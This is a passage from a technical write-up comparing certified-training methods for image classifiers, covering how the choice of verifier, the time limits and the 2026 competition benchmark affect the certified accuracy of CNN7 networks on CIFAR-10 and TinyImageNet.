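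| Training method | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB | Withstands attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The choice of verifier nearly reverses the ranking. MTL-IBP comes first and IBP last with MN-BaB, but with CROWN-IBP bounds MTL-IBP comes last, more than 30 points behind IBP. At this radius, the gains made since IBP therefore benefit only users who can run a complete verifier on every input. Someone who needs a certificate within milliseconds would do better with a network trained by IBP or CROWN-IBP.

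A better verifier could add at most the images that withstand attack but lack a certificate. The table shows 11 of these for the IBP network, 195 for SABR and 328 for MTL-IBP. If all of these are robust, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP is 11.6 points instead of the measured 8.4.

Full CROWN, which also computes linear bounds for the hidden layers, closes part of the gap. Kaulen and colleagues retrained CNN7 with published settings in their own code and certified the resulting networks with CROWN. At 2/255, the SABR network reached a certified accuracy of 46.29%, compared with the 62.84% that Müller and colleagues reported with complete verification. The two networks are different, but the retrained one had almost the same natural accuracy and withstood attack on 64.06% of the images, so most of the difference in certified accuracy must come from the verifier. The retrained MTL-IBP network reached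 50.09% with CROWN, compared with the 63.24% that De Palma and colleagues reported with a complete verifier.

At 8/255, complete verification matters much less. The retrained SABR network reached 34.47% with CROWN alone, less than a percentage point below the published 35.13%. This is consistent with the tightness measurements. SABR networks at this radius have a tightness near 1, so a better verifier can add little certified accuracy.

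### How long to let the verifier run

Complete verification can take more computing time than training. At 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,585 hours verifying the 11 networks on SABR's front, about seven times as long as the whole search had taken. Verification took an average of 52 seconds per image for SABR, 47 for MTL-IBP, 27 for CROWN-IBP and 7 for IBP.

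Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total for SABR to 227 hours and for MTL-IBP from 1,311 to 208 hours. Kaulen and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 fronts held under the shorter limit. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but a limit ten times shorter can reduce the time by at most a factor of ten. The reported hours fell by a factor of about seven for SABR and six for MTL-IBP.

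The two totals imply that a few images account for nearly all of the verification time. SABR's average drops from 52 to about 7.4 seconds per image under the shorter limit, so between 5% and 7.4% of the images must have taken longer than 100 seconds. Under the longer limit, the verifier spent at least 95% of its time on these images and probably reached no result for many of them.

A shorter limit affects the choice of settings less than the accuracy figures. Certified accuracy rises with the longer limit, so Kaulen and colleagues recommend short limits for finding good settings and long ones for final results. On TinyImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds to keep the fronts intact, which halved the total for SABR from 888 to 445 hours. They tested only networks that had passed the search's fast screening, so a shorter limit might matter more for others.

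Kaulen and colleagues argue that research should aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than for a few more certificates from ever longer time limits. Judging the methods by that standard would change their ranking.

### Certifiably trained networks as a test for verifiers

Some certifiably trained networks are hard enough to serve as test cases for the verifiers themselves. The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark called "Challenging Certified Training", based on CNN7 networks of standard and double width. Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each underlying network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Their results include:

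| Dataset and ε | Network | Natural | Certified | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |

The competition could use only a small part of these cases. Its rules cap the sum of all time limits in a benchmark at six hours, which allows 21 images at 1,000 seconds each or 216 at 100 seconds. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing that a network is robust therefore gains points on average only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16.

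The standard CNN7 at 2/255 has higher natural and certified accuracy than any network on the fronts of Kaulen and colleagues, who used the same verifier and time limit. However, the verifier timed out on 658 images. These timeouts alone would take 183 hours if it handled one image at a time. If all 658 images are robust, the network's true robust accuracy is 72.62%.

At 2/255, the wide network may well be the more robust of the two, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. It has more than twice as many timeouts, and its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, so its lower certified accuracy doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that extra width helps. At 8/255, both networks have few timeouts and their true robust accuracies lie within overlapping ranges, each less than two points wide, so extra width made little difference to robustness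 there.
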